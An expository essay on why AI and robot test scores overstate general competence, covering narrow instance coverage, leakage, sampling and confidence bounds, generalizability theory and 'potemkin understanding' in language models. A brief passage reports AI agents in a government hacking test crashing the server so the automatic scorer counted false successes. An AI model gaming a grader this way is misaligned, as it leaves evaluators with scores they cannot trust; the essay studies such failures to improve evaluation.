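# Passing a Test Without General Competence: Narrow Coverage of Instances in Robot and AI Evaluation

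## Tasks, instances and what a test score says

A robot or an AI system can pass a test of a task and still fail at that task in most of the situations where people would need it. Evaluators try a system on a limited number of cases, but readers take the result to apply to all cases of the same kind. Suppose a robot opens the door of a university laboratory ten times in ten attempts, and a newspaper reports that "robots can now open doors". The ten successes don't show how the robot would do at the door across the corridor, which has a round knob and swings the other way.

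*A Boston Dynamics robot can now open doors* (Beswick, 2018) described a company video in which a four-legged robot with a claw turned a door handle and let a second robot out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long complained that when people hear that a robot has performed some task, they credit it with general competence.

### The laboratory door in exact terms

A *task*, such as opening a door, is a kind of thing to do, and it covers many instances. An *instance* is one concrete case, with a particular door, handle, starting position for the robot and instruction. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) writes an instance as μ = M(x₁, …, xₙ), where M is the task and x₁, …, xₙ are the values of its parameters. For doors, the parameters would include the shape of the handle, how far it must turn, the stiffness of the spring and the light in the corridor. The number of tests needed to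 sample the instances equally densely grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so nobody can try them all. Burden also gives each task a distribution p over its instances (how often each one comes up, or how much it matters) and gives each system π an expected result ψ(π, μ) on each instance. For a door, that result could be the long-run share of attempts that succeed.

The *target domain* is the full set of instances that a claim about a system applies to. For the newspaper headline, this is roughly every door that people use; for "our robot opens the doors on the third floor", it might be fourteen doors. *Coverage* is the share of the target domain on which the system succeeds reliably. In Burden's notation, coverage is the probability that ψ(π, μ) is at least r for an instance drawn from the target domain according to p, where r is a chosen standard of reliability, say 0.9. A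 robot with a perfect record at one door could have coverage of 95% or nearly zero. A *favourable subset* is a set of test instances on which the system does better than on the target domain as a whole.

The headline is a *capability claim*, a statement of what a system can do that goes beyond the instances on which anyone tested it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates the steps that evaluators take from a benchmark result to a consequential claim, including generalising to further cases, reading the result as a capability, and applying it to another system. The headline depends on all three, since it goes from one door to "doors", from ten successes to "can", and from one robot to "robots". Narrow coverage is a failure of the step from one door to "doors". On the account that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning, *validity*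 belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test that produced it. Ten trials at the laboratory door are therefore a decent test of whether the robot opens that door, even if they don't support a claim about doors in general.

### What the robot learned

A robot's *policy* is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses the term only for systems that directly generate control commands, and excludes those in which a model chooses among ready-made skills.

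Developers typically train such a model on demonstrations. A person performs the task many times, by remote control or with a hand-held gripper, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Each recording carries an instruction, such as "open the door". The model then learns to predict the recorded actions from the images and the instruction, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes. Training favours a close match with the recordings, so if every recording shows the same door, it barely distinguishes a model that has learned how doors work from one that has learned that door's measurements, because both match the recordings about equally well.

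The usual score for a policy is its *success rate*, the percentage of runs that succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) calls this the dominant metric in the field. A *benchmark* is a published set of tasks with fixed rules, so that laboratories can compare scores. A policy's success rate on a benchmark is the percentage of runs that succeeded across the benchmark's instances. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audits five robot benchmarks and traces the failures it found to one cause, which is that people treat an average over a fixed set of test cases as evidence about a much broader domain.

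In an experiment very close to the imagined laboratory, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (*ContactBench 1.0*, 2026) trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of opening a 3D-printed door, whose knob had to turn 60 degrees to release the latch. On that door the policies succeeded in 30, 29, 30 and 29 of 30 attempts. The door's position varied within a 15-centimetre square, so even this test covered more than one instance. The researchers then swapped in doors that looked identical but needed about 72 or 80 degrees of turn. Three of the policies lost half their success at 72 degrees and nearly all of it at 80. Wrist measurements showed that these three turned the knob by about the same amount on every door, and succeeded on the new doors only when ordinary variation happened to carry the wrist far enough. The fourth policy, which used touch sensors, turned further when necessary and succeeded in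 80% of attempts at 72 degrees and 53% at 80. One of the other three also had touch input but did not adapt. When the researchers fitted a knob 5 millimetres smaller in diameter, all four policies failed ten times out of ten, because each closed the gripper only to the width that had suited the old knob.

Xiang and colleagues trained each policy specifically for this task and on this one door, so their result doesn't show that every current robot is this brittle. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation on a wide variety of generated doors. It then succeeded in 83% of its attempts at real doors that weren't used in training. The evaluation covered lever doors that push open, lever doors that pull open, and doors with a push bar, so it gives some support to a claim about doors of these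 kinds.

Studies also define "open" differently, which matters when comparing their success rates. Xiang and colleagues counted a success once the door was open by 5 degrees. *OpenHEART* (2026) required a third of the object's full range of motion, and notes that an earlier dataset accepted 30 degrees for doors. Xue and colleagues counted a success only when the robot had walked through and reached a point one metre past the frame. For someone who wants a parcel delivered to the room behind the door, a test of opening it by 5 degrees is a *subtask test*, which scores one component of a larger job by itself.

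### Other reasons why a score can mislead

A high score can be misleading even when the tester has chosen the doors well. People often confuse four other problems with narrow coverage, but they need different remedies.

Leakage occurs when the answers to a test were in the system's training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems drawn from public code repositories, each with a known human-written fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company probed could reproduce, for some of the problems, either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Given only a problem's identification code, one model produced details of the fix, including line numbers. Such a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. The laboratory robot has no answer to recall in that sense,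 since it must still grip the handle and turn it. Leakage and narrow coverage still overlap, because problems a model has already seen form a favourable subset, and demonstrations recorded at the door used in the test come close to a leaked answer. New, secret problems of the same sort would expose leakage, but new trials at the same door would not show whether the robot can open other doors.

Scoring loopholes are a different problem because the recorded successes are false. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. One of its in-house tests required AI agents to break into a server through a particular security flaw. Some agents simply crashed the server, and the automatic scorer counted this as a success. These false successes made up at least 4.8% of the logged attempts. The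 equivalent for the robot would be a sensor that registers "open" whenever the door rattles. A person watching the recording would notice that error at once, whereas a recording of the laboratory robot shows the door opening properly. Both problems occur when a loophole exists only in the test, because the instances with the loophole are then also a favourable subset.

Chance also affects a test score, especially when there are as few as ten trials. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is n/(n + 1.96²), which is 0.72 for ten trials. The table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) accordingly shows that ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 72% to 100%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026), which uses a slightly stricter formula, gives a lower bound of 83.2% for twenty out of twenty. Readers often can't calculate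 such an interval because papers don't report the number of trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands state how many trials a success rate is based on. But more trials reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. A thousand successes in a thousand attempts would raise the lower bound above 99%, but only for the success rate on the laboratory door. Narrow coverage is also a small-sample problem if one counts doors instead of attempts, because the robot was tested on only one.

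A test can also measure the wrong thing. In an early benchmark for answering questions about pictures, as Jiang and colleagues recount, a model could reach 87% accuracy on questions that began "Do you see a" by always answering "yes", without looking at the picture or reading the rest of the question. That is a *shortcut*, a way to score well without the capability the test is taken to measure. The laboratory robot, by contrast, does have a capability, though a small one. The distinction isn't sharp, because always answering "yes" worked only when "yes" was the right answer to so many of the questions, and those questions are a favourable subset for such a model. The benchmark's makers closed the shortcut by changing the instances, pairing similar pictures that called for different answers to the same question.

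Narrow coverage is close to what measurement theory calls "construct underrepresentation". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of this problem, in which researchers measure only part of the performance they care about. Repeating the test won't reveal it, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time while systematically under-covering its target.

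### Where favourable subsets come from

None of this requires deception. Boston Dynamics, the company behind the 2018 video, was candid about a follow-up it released about a week later. Crowe (2018), in *Boston Dynamics’ SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door*, quotes its explanation that a person off camera drove the robot up to the door, pointed its hand at the handle and gave the command to go. The robot did the rest by itself. Crowe also noticed that the robots in door videos never faced a round knob, and guessed that knobs were too difficult. A tester who wants a working demonstration naturally picks a door that the robot can manage, and a headline about the result leaves that choice out. *DoorBot* (2025) sampled more widely, though only from university buildings. It tested a robot on 20 doors in 8 buildings and started each trial from a random position near the door where the robot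 could see it.

When a policy is trained on instances close to those in the test, the test instances become a favourable subset even if nobody chose easy ones. ContactBench's 60-degree door was not noticeably easier for a person than its 80-degree door, but it was the one used in the demonstrations. How far success extends beyond the training instances has to be measured case by case. The policy in *Video2DoorTraversal* (2026), trained on a simulated copy of one door, was tested on three other doors and succeeded in 25, 31 and 29 of 35 attempts at each, or 81% overall. Those doors were similar in structure to the training door, so the result supports a claim about similar doors but does not show whether the policy could open a door with a round knob.

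A fixed test setup has the same effect through features that the tester never thought of as choices. Xue and colleagues criticise small imitation-learning studies that can test a policy only in the scene where they collected its training data, with the same background, lighting and even time of day. When they trained a version of their own policy without varying the look of the doors and rooms, it succeeded in 5% to 20% of attempts on unfamiliar surfaces, depending on the type of door. With full variation in surface textures and lighting during training, the range was 81% to 86%. The weaker version might have appeared competent in a test that never changed the surfaces or lighting.

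Selective reporting narrows the set of instances after the testing is over. A team might try its robot at six doors and show only the best attempt, perhaps just to keep the video short. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents similar selection among AI systems. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between chatbots' answers, allowed a few companies to test several variants of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of a gain like that is luck, since gains also appeared in trials with identical models, so selective reporting can raise a score through sampling noise as well as narrow coverage. In robotics, researchers often select among whole benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues observe that authors choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods to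 those, and that new papers almost always claim the best result on every benchmark they include.

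## How the choice of instances moves the score

A favourable subset can raise a score a long way, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a system covers a share c of the target domain. On those instances it succeeds at rate a, and on the rest it succeeds at a lower rate b. Its true success rate over the whole target domain is then

true rate = ca + (1 − c)b.

Suppose a robot covers 30% of the doors in a city. It opens those doors in 95% of attempts and the other doors in 5%, so its true success rate across the city is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32%. Now suppose the evaluators draw 90% of their test doors from the ones the robot covers, perhaps because they test in the same buildings where they recorded the demonstrations. The robot's expected score rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, although its abilities haven't changed.

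If q is the share of covered instances in the test, the expected score exceeds the true rate by (q − c)(a − b), which here is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The excess is zero if covered instances are as common in the test as in the target domain, or if the robot does equally well on all instances. Running more trials does not remove it. The test can also understate the true rate. If only 10% of the test doors came from the covered share, the expected score would be 14%. Evaluators cannot infer the true rate from the 86% alone, because a robot that opens 86% of all doors would get the same score on a representative test.

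In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues tested a robot policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, from demonstrations with nothing else on the table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts with other objects on the table, none of them red, but in only 4 of 50 with a second red object in view. Those rates imply about 69% success overall in a kitchen where a second red object is in view a tenth of the time, and 42% where it is in view half the time. Readers can use the two rates to estimate success in their own kitchen, which they couldn't do from a single average over an unstated mix of tables.

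Using two success rates is a simplification, because success often declines gradually, as it did in ContactBench when the knob had to turn further. In Burden's general version, the average score is the mean of ψ(π, μ), the score of system π on instance μ, over instances drawn from the distribution p. Changing p can therefore change the average even if ψ stays the same on every instance.

### Breaking the score down by feature

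In *Not a Number*, a 2022 paper at the AI conference IJCAI, Burnell, Burden and colleagues argue from this that an average success rate is a poor measure of ability. They imagine an agent (a program that acts in an environment) that must navigate to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The evaluators then add 1,000 easy trials with the reward directly in front of the agent. If it passes all of those, its success rate rises from 50% to 95%, though it is no better at navigating than before.

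Burnell and colleagues propose recording the features that should make each instance harder, then looking at how success varies with them. They tried this on data from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019. Developers entered agents for a simulated 3D arena, and the organisers tested them on problems the developers had not seen, mostly adapted from research on animal cognition. Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tests, in which the agent had to reach a reward in an open arena. They recorded the reward's size, its distance, and whether it lay in front of or behind the agent. They also recorded two features that shouldn't matter: the reward's colour and whether it lay to the left or right.

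An *agent characteristic grid* plots two of these features against each other for one agent. For example, one axis might show ranges of reward distance and the other ranges of reward size. The colour of each cell shows the agent's success rate on the instances in it, and fainter cells contain fewer instances. Two of the agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar overall success rates but very different grids. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and badly otherwise. Sparklemotion's results showed no clear pattern by size or distance, though a second grid showed that it did much better with rewards on one side than on the other. A user might well prefer Juohmaru, because they could limit it to tasks with large, close rewards.

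The features also help predict whether an agent will succeed. Burnell and colleagues fitted models to 75% of the results and used them to predict the other 25%. Predictions from each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time. A model given the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and front-or-back position was wrong 20.6% of the time. Adding the rest of the recorded features lowered the error rate only to 19.7%.

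They also calculate a capability score from the grid by averaging the success rates of all cells that contain at least one instance. A thousand extra easy trials would fall in the same one or two cells and barely change this score. On the competition data, the score correlated at 0.96 with the plain success rate, so the choice between them made little difference for most agents, though Burnell and colleagues expect the two to diverge if the mix of instances changes. Giving every cell equal weight is also a choice of p, and the resulting weights depend on where the researchers draw the lines between cells. The grids make gaps in testing visible but can't fill them in. Most rewards in the data lay at distances of 20 to 35, and none lay at 5 to 10 or at 45 to 50.

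### What random sampling buys

A grid works only if the evaluators have thought of the features that matter, and people are not good at guessing them. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues changed colours in the scenes used to test five manipulation policies. One policy did much worse with a new colour for a can and the floor, and a second, in another task, did much worse with a new colour for a square part. Replacing the original cube with a blue one made little difference to a third. An evaluator who draws test instances at random from the target domain doesn't need to know which features matter, because covered instances will appear in the test in about the same proportion as in the domain.

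Drawing instances at random also lets an evaluator calculate what success rate an unbroken run of successes supports. If a robot's true success rate is 90% and each trial uses a fresh, randomly drawn instance, the chance of 29 successes in a row is 0.9^29, or about 0.047. The chance is smaller for any lower true rate. An evaluator who sees 29 straight successes therefore has reasonable grounds for saying that the rate is above 90%, because such a run would occur less than 5% of the time if the rate were 90% or less. Twenty-eight successes would fall just short of this standard. By the same standard, a claim of more than 95% requires 59 straight successes, and a claim of more than 99% requires 299.

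*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the general form of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to calculate how many test runs are needed to certify a given level of reliability. The bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures in N trials is δ. With no failures, this reduces to (1 − p)ᴺ = δ. If δ is 5%, an evaluator needs 29 trials to claim more than 90% reliability when there are no failures, and 46 when there is one.

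The same 29 successes on chosen instances do not support that inference. The robot with a true rate of 32% has a 23% chance of 29 straight successes if it is tested only on doors it covers, but a chance of less than one in a hundred trillion on randomly drawn doors. The two records would look the same, so a reader can tell them apart only if the evaluators say how they picked the doors.

According to Vincent and colleagues, these bounds hold only if trials do not influence one another and conditions do not drift between them. They advise evaluators to write down the sampling rule and the number of trials before starting. Continuing until enough trials succeed breaks the assumption, and so does running trials as the laboratory darkens at sunset. The bound also applies only to the environment the samples came from. For the ice-pouring robot, their lower bound on the success rate, at 95% confidence,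 was 64.1% without the second red object in view and 3.5% with it.

In practice, the hard part is finding a population to draw instances from. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) starts with a distribution over real environments, which could cover objects, lighting, backgrounds, table textures and positions, and treats each trial as an independent draw from it. Nobody has a list of all the doors in the world, but a facilities office has a list of the doors in its building, and 29 successes on doors drawn from that list would support a claim about that building. Randomising only what is easy to randomise doesn't solve the problem. ContactBench shifted the position of its door, so it sampled positions but not doors.

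Even a perfect random sample, with one attempt per instance, measures the average success rate and not coverage. A robot that opens every door on 90% of attempts has the same chance of success at a randomly drawn door as a robot that always opens nine doors in ten and never opens the tenth, but only the first is useful to the person who lives behind the tenth door. To distinguish the two robots, an evaluator has to try the same doors more than once.

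### Why repeated trials are not new instances

Repeated trials are useful, but researchers often count each one as a new instance. Suppose a robot picks up household objects and succeeds every time with half of them and 40% of the time with the other half, so its average is 70%. A researcher chooses two objects at random and tries each of them 60 times, for a total of 120 trials. There is one chance in four that both objects come from the easy half and the score is 100%, and one chance in four that both come from the hard half and the score is about 40%. More trials with the same two objects would not correct this.

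The score varies for two reasons, and they average out at different speeds. The luck of which objects the researcher happened to get averages out only over objects. The luck of each attempt averages out over all the attempts. If the objects are a random sample and each gets the same number of trials, then

variance of the score = (between-object variance ÷ number of objects) + (within-object variance ÷ total number of trials).

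The between-object variance measures how much the success rate differs from one object to another. In the example, the rates of 1.0 and 0.4 are each 0.3 from the mean, so this variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-object variance measures how unpredictable an attempt is once the object is known. It is zero for the easy half of the objects and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the hard half, which averages to 0.12. A test of 120 trials could use 2 objects with 60 trials each or 20 objects with 6 trials each. With 2 objects, the variance of the score is 0.09/2 + 0.12/120 = 0.046, and the standard error (its square root, the typical size of the error) is about 0.21. With 20 objects, the variance is 0.09/20 + 0.12/120 = 0.0055, and the standard error is about 0.07.

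| Objects | Trials on each | Standard error for a claim about new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.04 |

A researcher who ignored the grouping and treated all 120 trials as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.04 in every row, which is about five times too small for the two-object study. That study works well for a claim about only those two objects, because the first term then drops out and the standard error is about 0.03.

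In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured how much the scores of language models that write code vary between problems and between repeated runs. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge, and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model either always passed or always failed about 80% of the problems, so most of the variation was between problems. Uncertainty intervals that pooled all the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. These figures come from one set of problems and one setting of the models' randomness, and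 repetition would have helped more with problems of medium difficulty.

New problems and new objects cost money, and Zhou and colleagues work out how to divide a budget between objects and trials. The most efficient number of trials per object is the square root of [(within-object variance ÷ between-object variance) × (cost of an object ÷ cost of a trial)]. In the household example, if finding and setting up a new object costs as much as twelve trials, each object should get four trials. They found that precision changes slowly around the optimum, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough.

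Abuelsamen surveyed papers on robot hands and found 40 that report how many unseen objects they tested. Half of those used ten or fewer. Abuelsamen proposes testing 20 objects with 5 trials each as a first screen, and 93 objects before claiming to know the success rate on unseen objects to within ten percentage points. *Physical AI* notes that trials can also share a setup, an operator or a continuous run of the robot, and recommends calculating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, runs or sites instead of single trials.

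None of this corrects for a biased choice of objects. If the researcher picks 20 objects that the robot handles well, the formula will give a small standard error around a score that is too high.

### From words to generalizability theory

Herbert Clark's 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised psychology experiments that had this problem. They tested many people on a handful of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Edmund Coleman's 1964 work. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter tests a group of people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Each can get the same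 result with new people by using the same words again, but both wrongly conclude that nouns and verbs differ in general, when the difference comes from the particular words they chose.

In statistical terms, they treated words as a *fixed effect*, as if the particular choice made no difference, when words were a *random effect*, a sample from a larger population. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that two standard tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. At ten times the intended rate, a test meant to find a difference only 5% of the time when none exists would find one half the time. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, say Clark's critique had a profound effect on how psychologists analyse experiments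 on language and memory, though they think misconceptions about it remained common. The same mistake occurs in brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that few researchers in that field would trust a comparison between two groups of five very different people, yet many make the equivalent comparison between small sets of pictures or other stimuli.

Ball and colleagues apply the critique to GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it how many times "mango" appeared in random 20-item lists of mangoes and peaches, and it was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points. The score fell to 29.6% when they replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and to 30.8% when they kept the fruit but made mangoes 70% of the list. The original margin of error was correct for lists made from "mango" and "peach" in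 equal proportions, because the 500 lists were a random sample of those, but it was far too small for a claim about counting in general.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, turns Clark's warning into a method for planning tests. An investigator first names the *facets* of a measurement, the conditions that could have been different, which for an essay exam might be the prompt and the rater. The investigator also states the *universe* of prompts and raters over which the result should hold. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* splits the variance of the exam scores into seven parts, with one each for students, prompts and raters, one for each of the three pairings, and a remainder. The student–rater part, for example, is large if some raters are especially lenient toward some students. The investigator estimates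 these parts in a first study, then uses them to predict how reliable the exam would be with more prompts or more raters. The household-object formula is a simple case with objects as the only facet.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues did the same for 22 benchmarks of AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). An AI agent here is a language model together with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Most of the benchmarks in their main dataset had results from only two or three scaffolds. Their reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being compared. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with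 another. Even an infinite number of similar test problems would raise the coefficient for models by no more than about 0.10. Similarly, if a robot study tries a hundred doors in one building, adding more doors there would do little to show how the robot performs in other buildings.

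## Why a short test can work for people and fail for machines

Driving examiners don't draw roads at random. They take a learner around the local streets for less than an hour, and the licence then covers motorways, mountain passes and weather that the learner has never driven in. Most people find this reasonable. When someone reasons in the same way about a machine, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

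1. The system passed these instances.
2. Whatever passes these instances can generally do the task.
3. Therefore the system can generally do the task.

The argument is valid, and anyone who watched the test can confirm that the system passed. Whether the argument is sound therefore depends on the second premise. That premise is a claim about test-takers in general, so no number of passes by one system can establish it. AI researchers seldom state it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that they mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that scores well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning.

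The same test can be strong evidence of general ability in one group of candidates and weak evidence in another, depending on how often candidates without the ability pass. Suppose half of all candidates can generally do the task, and they pass nine times in ten. If the other half pass one time in twenty, then 45% of all candidates are capable and pass, 2.5% are incapable and pass, and a candidate who passes is about 95% likely to be capable. But if the incapable half also pass nine times in ten, a candidate who passes is still only 50% likely to be capable. Robots trained on the same door used in the test are close to this second case.

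### Why the driving test works

An incapable person seldom passes a driving test, partly because the people who take it already have so much in common. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* contrasts a human driver with a computer vision program trained to spot pedestrians. The program can tell pedestrians from street signs but may not be able to read the signs. The driver cannot separate what they know about pedestrians from everything else they know. An examiner can therefore skip testing most of the abilities that driving requires, such as reading or expecting a child to run after a ball.

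People also tend to repeat their mistakes in similar situations. A learner who misjudges gaps in traffic will do so at many junctions, so half an hour of driving through junctions will probably reveal the problem. Similarly, an apprentice electrician who doesn't understand earthing will probably show it when wiring a circuit in front of an examiner.

Finally, examiners can learn from what happens after the test. If newly licensed drivers kept crashing on motorways, the licensing authority could add motorway driving to the test. This year's learners are much like those of ten years ago, so old records remain useful. The second premise is still not certain even for people, since some learners practise the local test route until they know every turn.

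A tester can't take any of this for granted with machines. A person who turned a knob 60 degrees and felt the latch still holding would turn it further, but three of the four ContactBench policies didn't. Few people would think to check whether a human who walks well can also turn a knob. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions robots that walked with a strikingly humanlike gait but could collapse if they also had to twist a doorknob. Humanoid robots have improved since then, as Xue and colleagues' door trials show.

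van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe a similar surprise in navigation. Researchers trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan until they could predict the next turn almost perfectly. A person who could do that would surely know the streets. When the researchers introduced detours that were valid but unlikely, the models' performance collapsed. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

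Classical test theory, which is used to analyze human tests, makes a related assumption. It models a score as φ = θ + ε, where θ is true ability and ε is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability, so errors cancel out over enough questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems violate this assumption because details such as a question's wording shift their performance systematically. They add a term for this shift, which gives φ = θ + s(x) + ε, where x stands for those features of the question. If all the questions share a style that suits the model, adding more questions in that style will not cancel the shift.

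Records of later performance are also harder to get for AI systems. Developers replace these systems quickly, and a new version trained on different data may fail in different situations. The old version's record is therefore weaker evidence about the new one than last year's drivers' records are about this year's drivers.

### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize the contrast between people and machines, using concepts instead of physical tasks. For the concept of a haiku, let X be the set of all relevant strings of text, including possible poems and definitions. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones.

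A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on every string in S is equal to f\*. A person who gets the keystone questions right must therefore have the concept right. Small keystone sets exist because human misunderstandings are few and orderly. Someone who believes that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

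Let F_l be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation agrees with f\* on the whole keystone set but differs from f\* on some other string. Each such string is a *potemkin*, named after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. It would be enough for F_l to lie inside F_h, because the keystones detect every misunderstanding in F_h. But they are not guaranteed to detect misunderstandings outside F_h, so a model with a misunderstanding that no person has ever had could pass an examination written for people.

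Random sampling still supports conclusions about the pool of questions sampled. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same pool. They object only to inferring from exam scores that the model can use the concept in other ways, such as writing a poem.

To find out how often that step fails, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. Each model first had to define a concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly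 explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out". In answer to a further question, it said correctly that the two words don't rhyme.

Two further procedures needed no human graders. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate query, judged whether it fitted the concept. In the other, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. The researchers also had it write some slightly wrong answers, to detect models that marked every answer correct. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then judged its own answer wrong.

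| What the model had to do | Published rate | Errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example under constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judge its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The two columns differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate wherever guessing would be right half the time, so that a rate of 1 means no better than chance. They call the self-grading figure a lower bound because a model may also approve a wrong answer without anyone noticing. The models rank differently on the two automatic checks. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself on fewer than 2% of its own examples, compared with 32% for GPT-4o, but it did worse on self-grading, at 33% compared with GPT-4o's 23%.

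*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. That is a fair warning, but the post goes too far by also halving the writing and editing rates, which according to the paper were never doubled. It also objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, so a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the analysis for models that had also classified several examples correctly, and checked whether those models got ten more right. The longer initial test brought only modest gains.

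The post's best point is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that the tasks were too hard with examples of failures that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. Each example is convincing, but they don't provide a human error rate to compare with the 28% or the 40%. Without one, it is easy to overestimate how well people would do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence.

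Later work on newer models shows why the human comparison matters. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered definitions of technical terms and asked models whether each one was correct. Every model missed the fault in 69 of the altered definitions, and 62 of those faults were structural, such as a missing part. One altered definition of "conversational" left out that the interaction was between a user and a system. The researchers concede that people would also find such omissions hard to spot, so a mistake that every model makes isn't necessarily one that people avoid.

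The formal definition also leaves no room for slips. Under it, a poet who miscounts the syllables of one haiku has an interpretation that differs from f\*, but nobody would say that the poet doesn't understand haikus. The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. For these seven models, a correct definition was weak evidence that the model could use the concept. It is still unknown how much weaker this evidence is for the models than for people.

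### Competence and performance

Linguists commonly separate slips from ignorance by distinguishing *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from *performance*, their use of it in real situations. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker who had no lapses of memory or attention. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and a linguist has to infer from it which rules the speaker knows.

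A system can pass a test without the competence people read into it, and it can also fail a test of something it can do. Firestone concentrates on the failures. When psychologists showed infants an object floating in mid-air, the infants stared at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. They knew that objects fall, but lacked the motor control to show it. An observer who only saw babies drop their toys, with no apparent concern for gravity, might conclude that they didn't know this.

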